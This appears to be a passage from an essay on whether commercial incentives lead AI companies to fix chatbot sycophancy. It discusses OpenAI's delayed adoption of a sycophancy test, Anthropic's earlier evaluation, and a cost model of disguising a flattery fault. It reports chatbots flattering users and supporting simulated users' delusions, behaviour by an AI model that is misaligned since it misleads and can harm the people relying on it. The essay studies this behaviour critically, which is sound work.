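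A company can also make a fault harder to notice instead of fixing it. Suppose that exposure would cost the company 100, and that a change of style would reduce the chance of exposure from 0.9 to 0.2 while leaving the chatbot's tendency to agree with users mostly intact. If the change costs 2 to make and 5 in lost engagement, its total expected cost is 27, including 20 for the remaining risk of exposure. A full repair costs 40 and doing nothing has an expected cost of 90, so disguising the fault is the cheapest option. Managers could choose it without intending to deceive anybody, since they may believe that the complaints were about style and that they have dealt with them.

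The rule leaves out several things that matter, starting with what staff care about. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a humanlike voice for ChatGPT that became so flirtatious during a livestream that the company cut the sound. Outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their work ended. This led OpenAI to work with MIT on its first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being. One of the researchers described it as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find". Most users weren't complaining about the problem, so the company had little obvious commercial reason to look for it.

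Law can also require a company to act when the repair isn't profitable, as with the search for child exploitation material. The rule assumes that managers know all four numbers, but OpenAI, for example, probably underestimated the chance of a backlash in April 2025. A manager may also give more weight to a guaranteed increase in users this month than to a possible scandal next year.

### Would companies do the work anyway?

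Researchers can use sycophancy tests to check whether companies adopt a known remedy without public pressure. In a simple test, they ask a model a question, ask it again with the user's opinion added, and count how often the answer moves toward that opinion.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Bing's outbursts in 2023 started another discussion inside OpenAI about how misaligned models might manipulate people. In April 2025, OpenAI still had no sycophancy test in its launch process, though it had recently identified sycophancy as a behavior for ChatGPT to avoid. The missing test astounded some AI experts.

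OpenAI was at least partly aware of the problem before the backlash. Staff were already working on such tests, and the company later decided that they needed to work faster. OpenAI was also researching mirroring, a chatbot's tendency to reflect a user's views or mood, though not as part of its launch process.

OpenAI did not add a sycophancy test of its own in the more than two years between Anthropic's evaluation and the April launch. It promised one on May 2, and 97 days later it released GPT-5 and published the model's sycophancy scores. Public ridicule seems to have prompted a change that the availability of a method had not, though part of the speed must have come from work already under way.

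The most likely explanation for the delay is that OpenAI gave the test a lower priority than work that had a deadline or addressed a visible failure. The company probably saw only a small chance of losing anything by waiting. Cost is unlikely to explain the delay, because testing a finished model is much cheaper than training one. OpenAI might have feared that a test would rule out popular versions, but none of the published accounts describes anyone rejecting a test for that reason.

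Anthropic's evaluation is evidence that a company can do this work without a scandal to prompt it. But Anthropic makes safety a large part of its identity and sales pitch, and its staff may have built the evaluation mainly because they thought it was important. Testing also doesn't guarantee a fix, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 still often supported simulated users' delusions in 2025.

This is one remedy at two companies, and it attracted attention because the delay ended badly. A better study would record when each company adopted the remedies that researchers had published by 2022, including those whose absence never caused a scandal. It might find that companies quietly adopt most remedies on time.

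OpenAI would probably have added a sycophancy test eventually, but it didn't add one in time to catch the model that most needed it, even though a rival had built one years earlier and OpenAI's own specialists were worried. This delay counts against the claim that companies would do such alignment work anyway and that outside researchers and funders should therefore spend their effort elsewhere.

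The claim that commercial pressure corrects chatbots is most convincing for faults such as open hostility, which companies have strong reasons to fix themselves. Outside research can provide a method for addressing flattery that a company can adopt quickly once it decides to act. Outside researchers are likely to add the most on users' private dependence on chatbots, because neither users nor the press can easily measure it.

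Independent tests can also make it less profitable to disguise a fault. In the earlier example, the company preferred to hide its chatbot's flattery because people would notice the disguised version only 20 percent of the time. If independent tests raised that chance to 40 percent, the disguise would cost 47 in total, more than the 40 for a full repair.
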